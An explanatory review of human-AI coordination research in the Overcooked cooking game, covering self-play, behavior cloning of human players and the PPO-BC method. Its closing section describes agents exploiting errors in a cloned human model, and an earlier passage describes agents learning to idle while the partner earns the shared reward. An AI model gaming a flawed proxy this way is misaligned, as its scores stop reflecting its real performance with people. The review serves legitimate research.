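# Training coordination agents from human gameplay and models of human bias in Overcooked

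## Why agents trained without people coordinate badly with them

Human-AI coordination is the study of artificial agents that work with a person on a shared task. Much of the research uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Researchers usually train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it plays a very large number of games and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned more reward. People can't play that many games, so the agent practises with a simulated partner. The easiest partner to make is a copy of the agent itself. Agents trained this way score very well with their copies but often work badly with people. Some research tries to close that gap with records of people playing the game, or with explicit assumptions about how people fall short of the best play.

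### The game

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the simplified game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they thought no existing environment had been designed to make coordination difficult. Two cooks move on a small grid. At each time step, each cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or interact. The effect of "interact" depends on the tile the cook is facing. For example, the cook picks up an onion at a dispenser and drops it in at a pot. A pot takes three onions, and the soup then cooks for 20 time steps. One of the cooks fetches a dish, fills it and carries it to the serving area, earning a shared reward of 20. The dispensers never run out, so time is the only limited resource.

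Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Later studies with people often use shorter games, and raw scores from different papers therefore do not line up. The original five kitchens, or layouts, have stayed in use:

- Cramped Room: a small shared space where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages: one cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup.
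- Coordination Ring: the cooks travel around a loop between opposite corners and have to keep out of each other's way.
- Forced Coordination: neither cook can serve a soup alone, though they cannot collide.
- Counter Circuit: a larger loop, where passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

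### What the agent should maximise

Formally, Overcooked is a two-player game with a set of states (where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in each pot), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward that both players share. A policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. Here π is the agent's policy, μ is the partner's, and J(π, μ) is the expected total reward the pair collects in one game.

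Self-play uses the same policy π for both players and looks for the π that maximizes J(π, π). A best response maximizes J(π, μ) for a partner whose policy μ is fixed, so the agent can treat that partner as part of the environment. When self-play converges, it reaches an equilibrium of the game (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*). The agent is then a best response to its own copy, but self-play does not train it to be a best response to any other partner.

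The partner who matters is a person, and people differ. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, treat the human population as a distribution D over policies, with people varying in style, skill and reaction speed. The training goal is then:

*Choose π to maximise the average of J(π, μ), where μ is a random draw from D.*

The ideal agent would be a best response to the whole population of people it might play with, but nobody knows the distribution of their strategies. Hu and colleagues note that if designers could accurately predict what people would do in any situation, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response to those predictions.

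A toy problem from the same paper shows how much depends on D. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play pair settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. Hu and colleagues wanted agents that could work with other agents built for meeting strangers, which was the original sense of "zero-shot coordination". (Overcooked researchers now use the term for any partner the agent has never met, including people.) For that purpose, the 0.9 lever is the right choice because it is the only one that stands out. But Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent paired with self-play agents should pull one of the nine at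 random, because those agents never pull the 0.9 lever. Each choice is a best response to a different set of partners, and the rules of the game alone cannot determine which one suits people.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more on a team

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but agents trained this way coordinate badly with people in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference to how the other player's mistakes affect the score. In their example, the agent goes left or right, and then the human does the same. Depending on the human's choice, the score is 1 or 8 if the agent went left, and 3 or 7 if it went right.

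Suppose an agent goes left or right, and a human then chooses the payoff, which is 1 or 8 on the left and 3 or 7 on the right. If the human is an opponent who wants the payoff to be small, the agent expects 1 from left and 3 from right, so it goes right. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. If the human is instead a teammate who wants the payoff to be large, the agent expects 8 from left and 7 from right, so it goes left. If the teammate makes a mistake, the pair gets 1, the worst possible result. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent plans for the most damaging reply, so any other reply can only help it. When the reward is shared, the agent plans for the most helpful reply, so a teammate's mistakes can only lower the reward.

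A small invented example shows when the agent ought to change its plan. Route A pays 8 if the partner does its part and 1 if not. Route B pays 5 whatever the partner does. If the partner fails with probability p, route A is worth

8(1 − p) + 1·p = 8 − 7p

on average, which beats 5 only while p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An agent practising with a competent copy of itself meets a p near zero and learns route A. With somebody who fails half the time it then averages 4.5, and with somebody who fails four times in five it averages 2.4. Assuming the worst about everyone has a price as well: with a partner who fails one time in ten, route A averages 7.3, and an agent that sticks to B gives up 2.3. The agent does not need the exact value of p, though. It needs to know which side of 3/7 the partner is on, so even a rough model of people could be worth having.

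The mix of partners also matters. Suppose half of all partners fail one time in ten and the other half fail nine times in ten. An agent that must choose without knowing which kind of partner it has should take B and get 5. An agent that could tell them apart would take A with reliable partners and B with unreliable ones, and average 6.15.

Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which the human stands near a clean dish and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. The best joint plan is for the human to turn round and fetch an onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the human seems about to pick up the dish. An agent that assumes its partner will act optimally keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, and both cooks end up doing the same job.

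### How self-play settles on its own conventions

Coordination can fail even when neither player makes a mistake. Treutlein and colleagues describe two robots on a collision course that can each swerve left or right. Self-play picks a side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time, although each has a good policy. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem because all their optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents.

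More self-play does not help much, because agents in a cooperative game stop exploring once they find a plan that works, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Neither agent gains by deviating from the plan alone. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, each side keeps gaining by exploiting the other, so self-play keeps producing new situations to learn from.

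In Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents move only clockwise or only counterclockwise for a given part of the task, and keep colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting beside it while the human filled the bottom one. The researchers label these informal observations as speculation, but they fit the study's scores, in which agents trained with an imitation of human players did better with real people overall than self-play agents did.

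Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per layout from different random seeds, then compared each agent's score when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) to its score when paired with the other nine (cross-play). They then trained ten more agents, but periodically paired them with one another, saved every tenth state of the resulting games, and started later training games from those states. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a convention together.

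| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from poor state coverage. A partner with slightly different timing puts the agent in a situation it has never seen, and the agent fails even though the two plans are compatible. The Forced Coordination results support this almost completely. The evidence from Coordination Ring is less clear. Cross-play scores doubled there, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remain, and direction of travel matters most in this layout. Poor state coverage and conflicting directions of travel probably both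 contribute.

How well artificial agents coordinate with each other is also a weak guide to how well they will coordinate with people. The table shows no real gap in Cramped Room. Yet when Gessler and colleagues tried the agents from the 2019 web demonstration in that kitchen and put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. These failures apparently don't occur among ten agents trained with one algorithm. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports that agents generally scored lower with people than with each other in a 40-participant study, and attributes this to differences in how well participants knew the game.

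Self-play does better when the kitchen changes from game to game. Jha and colleagues trained agents in self-play on a very large number of generated layouts, then tested them with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, neither of which the agents had seen. These agents outscored agents trained in the test kitchen with a pool of simulated partners, but scored lower than E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method in the comparison. So agents trained without people can still play well with them, but varying the kitchen does not rid the agents of conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and found that, from one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a simpler task, where two players must meet at the same goal, agents trained this way coped with new goal positions but lost points with new partners.

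### Where knowledge of people can enter training

With one extra term, the training goal has three places where a designer can put knowledge of people:

*Choose π to maximise the average of J(π, μ), where μ is a random draw from D, minus λ · d(π, h).*

Here h is a policy learned from records of human play, d measures how far the agent's policy departs from h, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. In ordinary training, λ is zero.

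Most work changes μ, the simulated partner. This partner can be a behavior-cloned model, a model of noisy or consistently flawed play, a partner with hidden rewards, or one drawn from a generative model of many partners. An agent can train with any of these using the same reinforcement learning as before. The best-known example is PPO-BC, an agent trained with a model behavior-cloned from human play.

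Human-regularized reinforcement learning methods add a penalty term to the agent's own objective. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to build human-like test partners for the cooperative card game Hanabi.

That leaves D, which sets how often the agent trains with each kind of partner. Human-adaptive sampling, from Liang and colleagues, uses human records to set these frequencies. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adversarial partner selection, which selects partners based on the agent's current weaknesses and can run without human records. Designers can also combine the entry points. For example, Liang and colleagues can learn simulated partners from human games, then use human games again to choose which of them the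 agent trains with.

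## Recording human play and cloning a player from it

To build a simulated person for an agent to practise with, researchers usually record people playing together, then train a small network to predict a player's next action from the state of the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues established this method in 2019, and researchers still use their recordings. Zhang and colleagues cloned players from those recordings in 2026 to test their own agents.

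### The 2019 recordings

Carroll and colleagues put the game on a web page and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. People played in pairs. Each game was meant to last about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the games the researchers later used to score agents.

They then removed games that ended early and games with very low scores. They set the score cut-off at roughly what one person could score working alone, which in Cramped Room was 220 points, or eleven soups in 1,200 steps. They also set a cut-off for Forced Coordination, although this standard can't apply literally there because a lone cook cannot serve anything.

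| Layout | Score cut-off | Games kept, 2019 paper | Games counted, 2026 paper (training + held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | 14 + 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | 14 + 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | 13 + 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | 9 + 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | 13 + 5 |

The 2019 counts total 76 games, or about 91,000 steps, with two players acting at each step. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also describe their data as the 2019 set but list 86 games. Neither paper explains the ten extra games. A looser filter could account for them, but either way, the clones in the two papers did not learn from exactly the same games.

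Carroll and colleagues do not give the speed of their interface, so the hours of play have to be estimated from the speeds used in later studies. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) uses steps of a quarter of a second, while *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) fits 2,400 steps into four minutes, or ten a second. At those speeds, the whole 2019 set would come to between 2.5 and 6.3 hours of play, and a single layout to between half an hour and an hour and a quarter. This is a tiny amount of data by the standards of machine learning.

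### From a recording to a clone

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues randomly divided the games into two groups. They used one to train the clone that the agent would practise with and the other to train the held-out clone for testing. Both players in a game were always in the same group, but the two groups came from the same pool of players and had passed the same filter.

A recorded game is a list of states, each with the two players' actions and the reward. The researchers split each game into two single-player records, one for each player's actions. The other player remains in the state as part of the surroundings. On a layout with 16 games, each clone gets eight, which become 16 single-player records containing about 19,000 examples of a state and the action a person took in it. Setting aside 15 per cent to check the clone's predictions leaves about 16,000 examples for learning,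 or only about 12,000 in Forced Coordination. By comparison, agents trained in small populations in the same study each practised for between 5 and 11 million steps.

With so few examples, a network is unlikely to learn on its own what matters in a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues gave their reinforcement learning agents a complete description of the state as 20 grids the size of the kitchen, each marking one kind of fact, such as where the objects on the counters are. For the clones, they replaced the grids with 64 hand-designed numbers. Most of these give positions relative to the player, including those of the other player and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser and serving area. The nearest pot in each condition (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready) has a separate entry. Other numbers record which way the player is facing, whether there is an empty counter next to the player,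 and the player's position in the kitchen.

Relative positions let the clone reuse what it learns. If people holding an onion usually walk towards a pot two tiles to their left, the network can learn this in one corner of the room and apply it in another. With the full grids, it would have to learn the two cases more or less separately. However, relative positions require the designers to decide in advance what a player could be paying attention to. The clone's input includes the position of the nearest onion but not the second nearest, and it includes nothing about earlier moments.

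The 64 numbers feed into a network with two layers of 64 units, which outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln π(a | s) over all the examples. Here a is the action the person took in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gave it.

Suppose a player is holding an onion in front of a pot that already has two, and the network gives these (invented) probabilities: interact 0.60, stay 0.20, left 0.10, up 0.05, right 0.03, down 0.02. If the person interacted, the loss for that example is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The loss is 1.61 if the person stayed put and 3.91 if they moved down. A network that gave all six actions equal odds would have a loss of 1.79 whatever the person did.

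If the same state comes up ten times in the records, and people interacted seven times and stayed put three times, the network above would average 0.84. A network that put 0.99 on "interact" and 0.002 on each of the other actions would average 1.87, worse than blind guessing, because it would score 6.2 on each "stay". A network that gives "interact" 0.7 and "stay" 0.3 would average 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the clone towards what people did and how often, whether or not it was the best move, so a clone of hesitant players should hesitate too.

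Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's play from human play and rewards the imitator when that network mistakes its play for a human's. In preliminary experiments it gave worse models than behavior cloning, so they dropped it. For each layout, they made five training clones and five held-out clones from different random seeds, then picked one of each by hand so that the held-out clone scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a real person would usually outplay an imitation.

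### How clones fail

The first problem Carroll and colleagues noticed was that clones got stuck. Two of them would keep walking into each other because a clone has no memory, so if its action changes nothing, it faces the same state again with the same odds. A clone that gives a blocked move a probability of 0.95 takes 20 steps on average to try something else, whereas a person would give up after two or three.

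Carroll and colleagues patched this with a hand-written rule that makes a clone take a random action whenever it has been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clones. But the fix is crude, because people sometimes stand still for a good reason, such as waiting for a soup to cook.

A clone normally chooses its actions with some randomness, which also helps it get unstuck. For one set of experiments, the researchers needed a clone whose actions a planning program could predict, so they made it always take its most likely action. When they paired the planner with a held-out clone that it had not planned for, the two often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

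Drift, in which one mistake by the clone leads to others, is harder to spot. The records contain only states that pairs of people reached, so the clone's predictions are reliable only near those states. When the clone makes a move that no person would make, it can land in a state with no close match in the records. Its next prediction is then worse, which can take it further away. Even a clone with only a 1 per cent chance of making such a move at each step would make at least one in 98 per cent of 400-step games. The records show how people recover from their own mistakes, but not how to recover from mistakes that only the clone makes.

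A new partner makes drift worse, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning may play in ways that no recorded partner did and so lead the clone into unfamiliar states even if the clone has made no mistake. Carroll and colleagues suggest a standard remedy, which is to record people playing with the current agent, add those games to the data, retrain the clone, and repeat, though each round requires recruiting people again.

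Drift also explains why a clone can predict people well and still play badly. Carroll and colleagues later used the same cross-entropy loss to check how well various models predicted the people in their user study. The clones did reasonably well and the self-play agents did poorly. The true gap was wider than the figures showed, because the researchers had to set a minimum probability of 0.001 for the action a person took. This helped the self-play agents most, since they most often gave that action almost no probability. But the test scores each prediction separately, always from a state that a real person reached. In a full game, the clone's own actions help determine which state comes next.

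Carroll and colleagues paired each clone with itself for 100 games of 400 steps. Most clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Lack of data could be part of the reason in Forced Coordination, which has the fewest recorded human games, but Counter Circuit has only one fewer than Cramped Room. A likelier cause is that good play in both kitchens depends on passing things across a counter. One player has to put an onion down and leave it, and the other has to come and get it, so the pass fails if either clone misses its part.

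### One clone for many people

A clone could avoid all these failures and still represent people in general poorly. In the worked example, people interacted seven times out of ten and stayed put three times. Those counts could come from one player who varies between the two actions, or from seven players who always interact and three who always wait. Both cases give the same loss and the same clone. In the second case, the clone varies between the two actions even though no real player does.

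Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, looked for this kind of gap in the clones that Carroll and colleagues had released. For each player in every game, they calculated the share of the onions in the pots that the player had put there and the share of the delivered soups that the player had delivered. A player who placed nine of 15 onions and delivered one of five soups would have shares of 0.6 and 0.2. They plotted these shares for the games of the clones and of the original human players in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The clones' games covered only part of the area that the human games covered.

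Some narrowing is to be expected, because each clone learned from only half of the games and is a single fixed policy. Its games differ only by chance and by what its partner does, while people also differ in how they like to play. Yu and colleagues compared the two groups by eye on a plot and did not measure the gap. The two shares also leave out much of how someone plays, such as which way round the ring they walk. Still, how a pair divides the work is an important part of coordination. An agent that practises only with a clone that does a bit of everything gets little practice with somebody who fills pots all game and never delivers a soup.

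At least some people have a steady way of playing, which a clone trained on everyone's games together averages out. Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, recorded 14 people playing ten games each of a modified Overcooked with a waiter who takes orders and a chef who cooks them. Each person played both roles. An algorithm that did not know who had played which game sorted the games into three styles. For 13 of the 14 players, at least half of their games fell into one style, and the remaining player said they had deliberately varied their strategy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about nine of the 14 would have passed the same test if every game had been randomly assigned to one of three equally common styles. But two players had eight and nine of their ten games in a single style, which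 is hard to attribute to chance.

People also adapt as they play. Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn an agent's habits during a game and start keeping out of its way. The researchers' clone cannot adapt this way because it reacts only to the current state, so it follows the same rules throughout a game.

### What the score filter removes

Filtering out low-scoring games narrows the range further before any training starts. The filter was reasonable because each clone learns from only about eight games. A single game in which someone stopped playing would make up about an eighth of the data, and the clone would learn to stand idle. Few designers would want an agent to train with an idle partner.

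But a low score can also come from a beginner who is trying, and beginners are likely to be among the agent's real partners later. When Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers to play with their agents, more than 90 per cent had never played Overcooked. The route example from the previous section shows how leaving such people out could hurt an agent's results. Suppose again that half of all partners fail one time in ten and the other half nine times in ten. If the filter removes every game by the second half, an agent trained with the clone chooses the risky route A, which averages 7.3 with the clone. With the real mix of partners it averages 4.5, less than the 5 the agent would get by always taking route B.

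The filter is also imprecise because it keeps or removes players in pairs, so a beginner with a strong partner stays in the data and a competent player whose partner gave up is removed. Carroll and colleagues report how many games remained after the filter but not how many there were before, so the number removed is unknown. The clones are best understood as models of people who worked together at least moderately well.

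### Later recordings

Researchers have recorded many more games since 2019, but most of the recent ones pair a person with an agent, not with another person:

- Yu and colleagues assigned 12 volunteers to each of five layouts. Three came from the 2019 set, and the other two, Distant Tomato and Many Orders, added tomato soups. Each volunteer was to play 24 scored games, or 1,440 in all.
- *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* had each participant play three games of 2,400 steps, one with each of three agents, in an open kitchen, a hallway or a forced-coordination kitchen.
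- Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play six games of 200 steps each, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. That makes 438 games and nearly 88,000 steps, almost as many as in the whole 2019 set.
- *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) collected human-agent games to test whether a program can infer what a partner is able to do. People with the same abilities at the same task still played in different ways, which made the inference harder.

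Recordings for cloning also exist outside Overcooked. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners, includes human games of a foraging task called LBF. Each participant again played with a bot, for two practice games and eight recorded ones of up to 50 steps each.

Researchers cannot simply pool these games with the 2019 recordings, first because the interfaces run at different speeds. Someone who presses three keys a second will "stay" in one step out of four when the game runs at four steps a second, and in seven out of ten when it runs at ten. A clone copies those frequencies, so the same person would produce two quite different clones. Yu and colleagues had a related problem with their agents, which moved so much faster than people that the volunteers felt they could contribute little. The team added seven idle steps before every agent move.

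The second obstacle is that people may behave differently when they know their partner is a machine. In the user study by Carroll and colleagues, many participants didn't seriously try to cook. They watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. The researchers removed 41 games, some for this reason and others because the recordings were broken or too short. A clone trained on all the recordings would have learned to imitate the deliberate blocking. But games with agents also contain the states that are missing from games between people, and a clone needs examples of those states to serve as an agent's training partner.

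## Training the agent against a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues froze the clone and trained an agent by having it play with the clone for millions of steps. The agent's name, PPO-BC, combines the behavior-cloned partner with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. They deliberately kept the method simple, reasoning that if even a naive model of people improved the agent, more sophisticated models would too.

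### The clone as part of the kitchen

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the kitchen goes from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. A frozen clone takes action b with a fixed probability π_BC(b | s), so its behavior can be folded into the rules of the kitchen:

*T_BC(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_BC(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)*

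The sum covers the clone's six possible actions. The agent's own action is the only one left to choose, so this is a single-agent problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response to the clone.

Suppose the agent and the clone stand on either side of an empty tile, and neither moves if both step towards it. If the clone steps forward with probability 0.3, the agent's own step works 70 per cent of the time, as if the floor were slippery. If the clone steps forward with probability 0.9 whenever it is carrying a soup, the agent does better to wait when it sees the soup. During training, the simulator draws one action for the clone at each step and the agent learns from what happens, so there is no need to compute a sum over the clone's possible actions.

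A self-play agent learns the same way, but using its copy's probabilities instead of the clone's. A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues compared this to learning with the wrong transition rule, and was not surprised that training with a faithful model of people would work better. It was less obvious that a network trained on about eight games per kitchen would be faithful enough.

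The formula assumes that the partner's probabilities depend only on the current state. The clone nearly meets this condition, since only its rule for getting unstuck uses earlier steps, but people do not meet it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) treats the general case, in which a partner may react to any earlier event, as a problem where the agent cannot see everything that matters.

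### Why training starts in self-play

Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned very little. Carroll and colleagues found that in most layouts these agents ended up letting the clone collect the reward alone.

The reward is shared, so an agent earns points even when it does nothing. Judging by the score cut-off for the human recordings, one person working alone in Cramped Room could earn roughly 220 points in 1,200 steps, or about 73 in a 400-step game. If the clone cooks that well, an agent standing idle in a corner also gets about 73 points. An untrained agent's first attempts to help will probably block the clone's path and lower the score, so training can teach it to stay idle before it has learned to cook. In self-play, the agent's partner is a copy that also starts out unable to cook, so the pair has to learn in order to score.

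Carroll and colleagues therefore trained the agent in self-play first, then gradually replaced its copy with the clone. They made an exception for Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a soup alone and an idle agent earns nothing.

| Layout | Self-play only until | Clone only from | Extra rewards end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.5 million steps | 3 million | 1 million |
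| Asymmetric Advantages | 1 million | 7 million | 6 million |
| Coordination Ring | 2 million | 6 million | 5 million |
| Forced Coordination | no self-play | the start | 4 million |
| Counter Circuit | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |

The share of self-play falls linearly between the two points. In Cramped Room, at 1.75 million steps, the agent trains half with its copy and half with the clone. The last column refers to small rewards for useful actions, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish while a soup is cooking. Early in training, the agent almost never completes a soup by accident, so without these rewards it would have almost nothing to learn from. The small rewards shrink steadily to zero, after which the agent is rewarded only for serving soups.

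The algorithm updates the policy after every 12,000 steps of play, equivalent to 30 full games. The Cramped Room agent plays 3 million steps, or 7,500 games and 250 updates, before it trains purely with the clone. The clone learned from eight human games, each longer than the agent's.

### Scores with the held-out clone

Carroll and colleagues first tested their agents with the held-out clone, which had learned from the other half of the human games. They compared PPO-BC with three kinds of agent:

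- A self-play agent.
- An agent from population-based training, in which three agents practise with each other and a copy of the best one, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replaces the worst.
- An imitation agent, which is simply the training clone put to work as the agent.

They also trained a ceiling agent using the same procedure as PPO-BC, but with the held-out clone that would be its partner in the test. Each result is an average over 100 games of 400 steps, with five training runs for each reinforcement learning method. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without giving their values.

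The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but much worse with the held-out clone. With the clone, they struggled to match even the imitation agent. PPO-BC beat them both and came closer to the ceiling.

Part of the self-play agents' loss was unavoidable because the clone is a weaker cook than a second self-play agent. This part is the difference between the score of a self-play pair and that of the ceiling agent, which had a perfect model of its partner and still generally scored lower. The rest of the loss, from the ceiling down to the self-play agent's actual score, came from playing the wrong way for this partner. PPO-BC recovered much of that, and the remainder reflects the differences between the two clones.

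In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent paired with the clone outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the role the clone played there is hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

This test favours PPO-BC because the clone it trains with and the held-out clone it is tested with have the same 64 inputs, kind of network and rule for getting unstuck, and both learned from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues accept that the training clone is probably closer to the held-out clone than to a real person.

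### Imitation as the agent's own policy

The imitation agent is a useful baseline, although a reviewer of the 2019 paper questioned it because the agent's job is to work with a person, not to act like one. The imitation agent and PPO-BC depend on the same human games, but only PPO-BC uses them to work out which of its own actions earn the most. The imitation agent copies people's hesitations along with their good habits, and it can rarely do better than the people it learned from. In the simulation, it scored far below the ceiling.

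Niemantsverdriet (2023), in *Improvements in Imitation Learning for Overcooked*, tried to improve this approach using the 2019 recordings. The standard imitation agent was especially weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the 2019 clones had also done badly. Cutting its inputs from 96 numbers to about 50 made little difference. Adding both players' last five actions to the inputs made the agent considerably worse when its partner was a self-play agent or a hand-written program. In the recordings, these actions always came from people, so a partner with different habits gave the network inputs unlike any it had learned from. Niemantsverdriet blames the small, low-quality dataset for much of the poor performance.

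### Planning with the right and the wrong partner

Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that search for a good plan instead of learning by trial and error. A "coupled" planner works out the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, observes its partner's action, and plans again. It always assumes that its partner will follow the best plan from then on. The other planner uses a clone to predict what its partner will do in each state and plans around those predictions. The search was so slow that the team could run it on only two layouts. They used games of 100 steps and multiplied the scores by four.

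Two coupled planners playing together outscored a pair of self-play agents. When paired with the held-out clone, the coupled planner scored far below what was possible. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the planner expected its partner to waste no steps and the clone was much slower. Re-planning after every step did not help enough, since each new plan repeated the same mistake.

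A planner that used the held-out clone as its model did much better. But a planner that used the training clone as its model could do much worse when paired with the held-out clone, because of the loops described in the previous section. The clones in this experiment were deterministic, so if the planner wrongly predicted that its partner would step aside, it could repeat the mistake until the game ended.

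PPO-BC trained with the same kind of imperfect model, but its performance did not collapse. One likely reason is that its clone acted at random some of the time, so the agent had to learn to respond to many different partner actions, while the planner prepared for only one in each state. The planning result therefore suggests that it is risky to treat a clone's best guess as certain. It is weaker evidence about whether planning or learning produces the better partner.

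### The study with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with only one of three agents (self-play, population-trained or PPO-BC), for 400 steps per game. The study did not include the imitation agent.

PPO-BC scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all the games, the type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). PPO-BC outscored the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some layouts, people scored higher with PPO-BC than pairs of people had scored with each other.

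The overall result is better supported than the results for individual kitchens. A reviewer noticed that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens, and asked whether the test distinguished between kitchens. Another pointed out that everyone played the kitchens in the same order, so people had more practice by the later ones. This should not favour one agent over another within a kitchen, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable.

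The result above also depends somewhat on excluding games in which people made no serious attempt to cook. When Carroll and colleagues included those games, PPO-BC still beat the population-trained agent, but its lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). They report p < .01 for the overall effect here, although F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to a p of about .018. The excluded games were spread fairly evenly, with 15 from PPO-BC, 15 from the population-trained agent and 11 from self-play.

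PPO-BC's advantage was smaller with people than with the held-out clone. The clone it trained with predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted another clone, so PPO-BC had learned to play with a partner only roughly like them. This mismatch mattered most in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

People also made up for the other agents' faults. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even when the human stood in the way. A person can learn this and move, but the held-out clone never does. Carroll and colleagues guess that this adaptation helped the self-play agents more than PPO-BC, which gave people less to adapt to.

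A third difference is that the agents people played with were not quite the same as those in the published simulation. The team improved its training settings after the user study, then reran the simulations but not the study. The size of the gap between the two results is therefore approximate.

### How PPO-BC plays

In Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agent used only the top pot, PPO-BC learned to use either pot depending on the situation. The clone fills both pots, as people do, so an agent that waited by only one would have missed soups throughout training.

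In Coordination Ring, PPO-BC could lead or follow. When it was taking a dish to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions to the pots, it tended to go around the ring in the direction the person had chosen. Carroll and colleagues offer these descriptions as speculation too, and did not count how often each behavior occurred.

From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, PPO-BC left the clone to do most of the hard work. The self-play phase was supposed to prevent this, so the schedule doesn't always work.

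### How the agent learns the clone's mistakes

Reinforcement learning looks for whatever earns the most with the clone, including plans that work only because the clone is wrong about people. For any policy π, the score with the clone can be split into two parts:

*J(π, clone) = J(π, people) + e(π)*

Here e(π) is how much the clone overstates π's performance with people. Training raises the total, whether the gain comes from better performance with people or from a larger e(π).

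Suppose an ordinary plan earns 100 points with either a person or the clone. In another plan, the agent leaves dishes on a counter that people never use, and the clone, which has no examples of this, happens to pick each one up and take it to the pot. This plan earns 130 points with the clone but 60 with people, who ignore the dishes. Because the agent is trained on its score with the clone, it learns the second plan. More training may make the agent worse with people, since a longer search has more chances to find such plans.

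Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to lead the clone into unfamiliar states, because it can exploit the clone's errors there.

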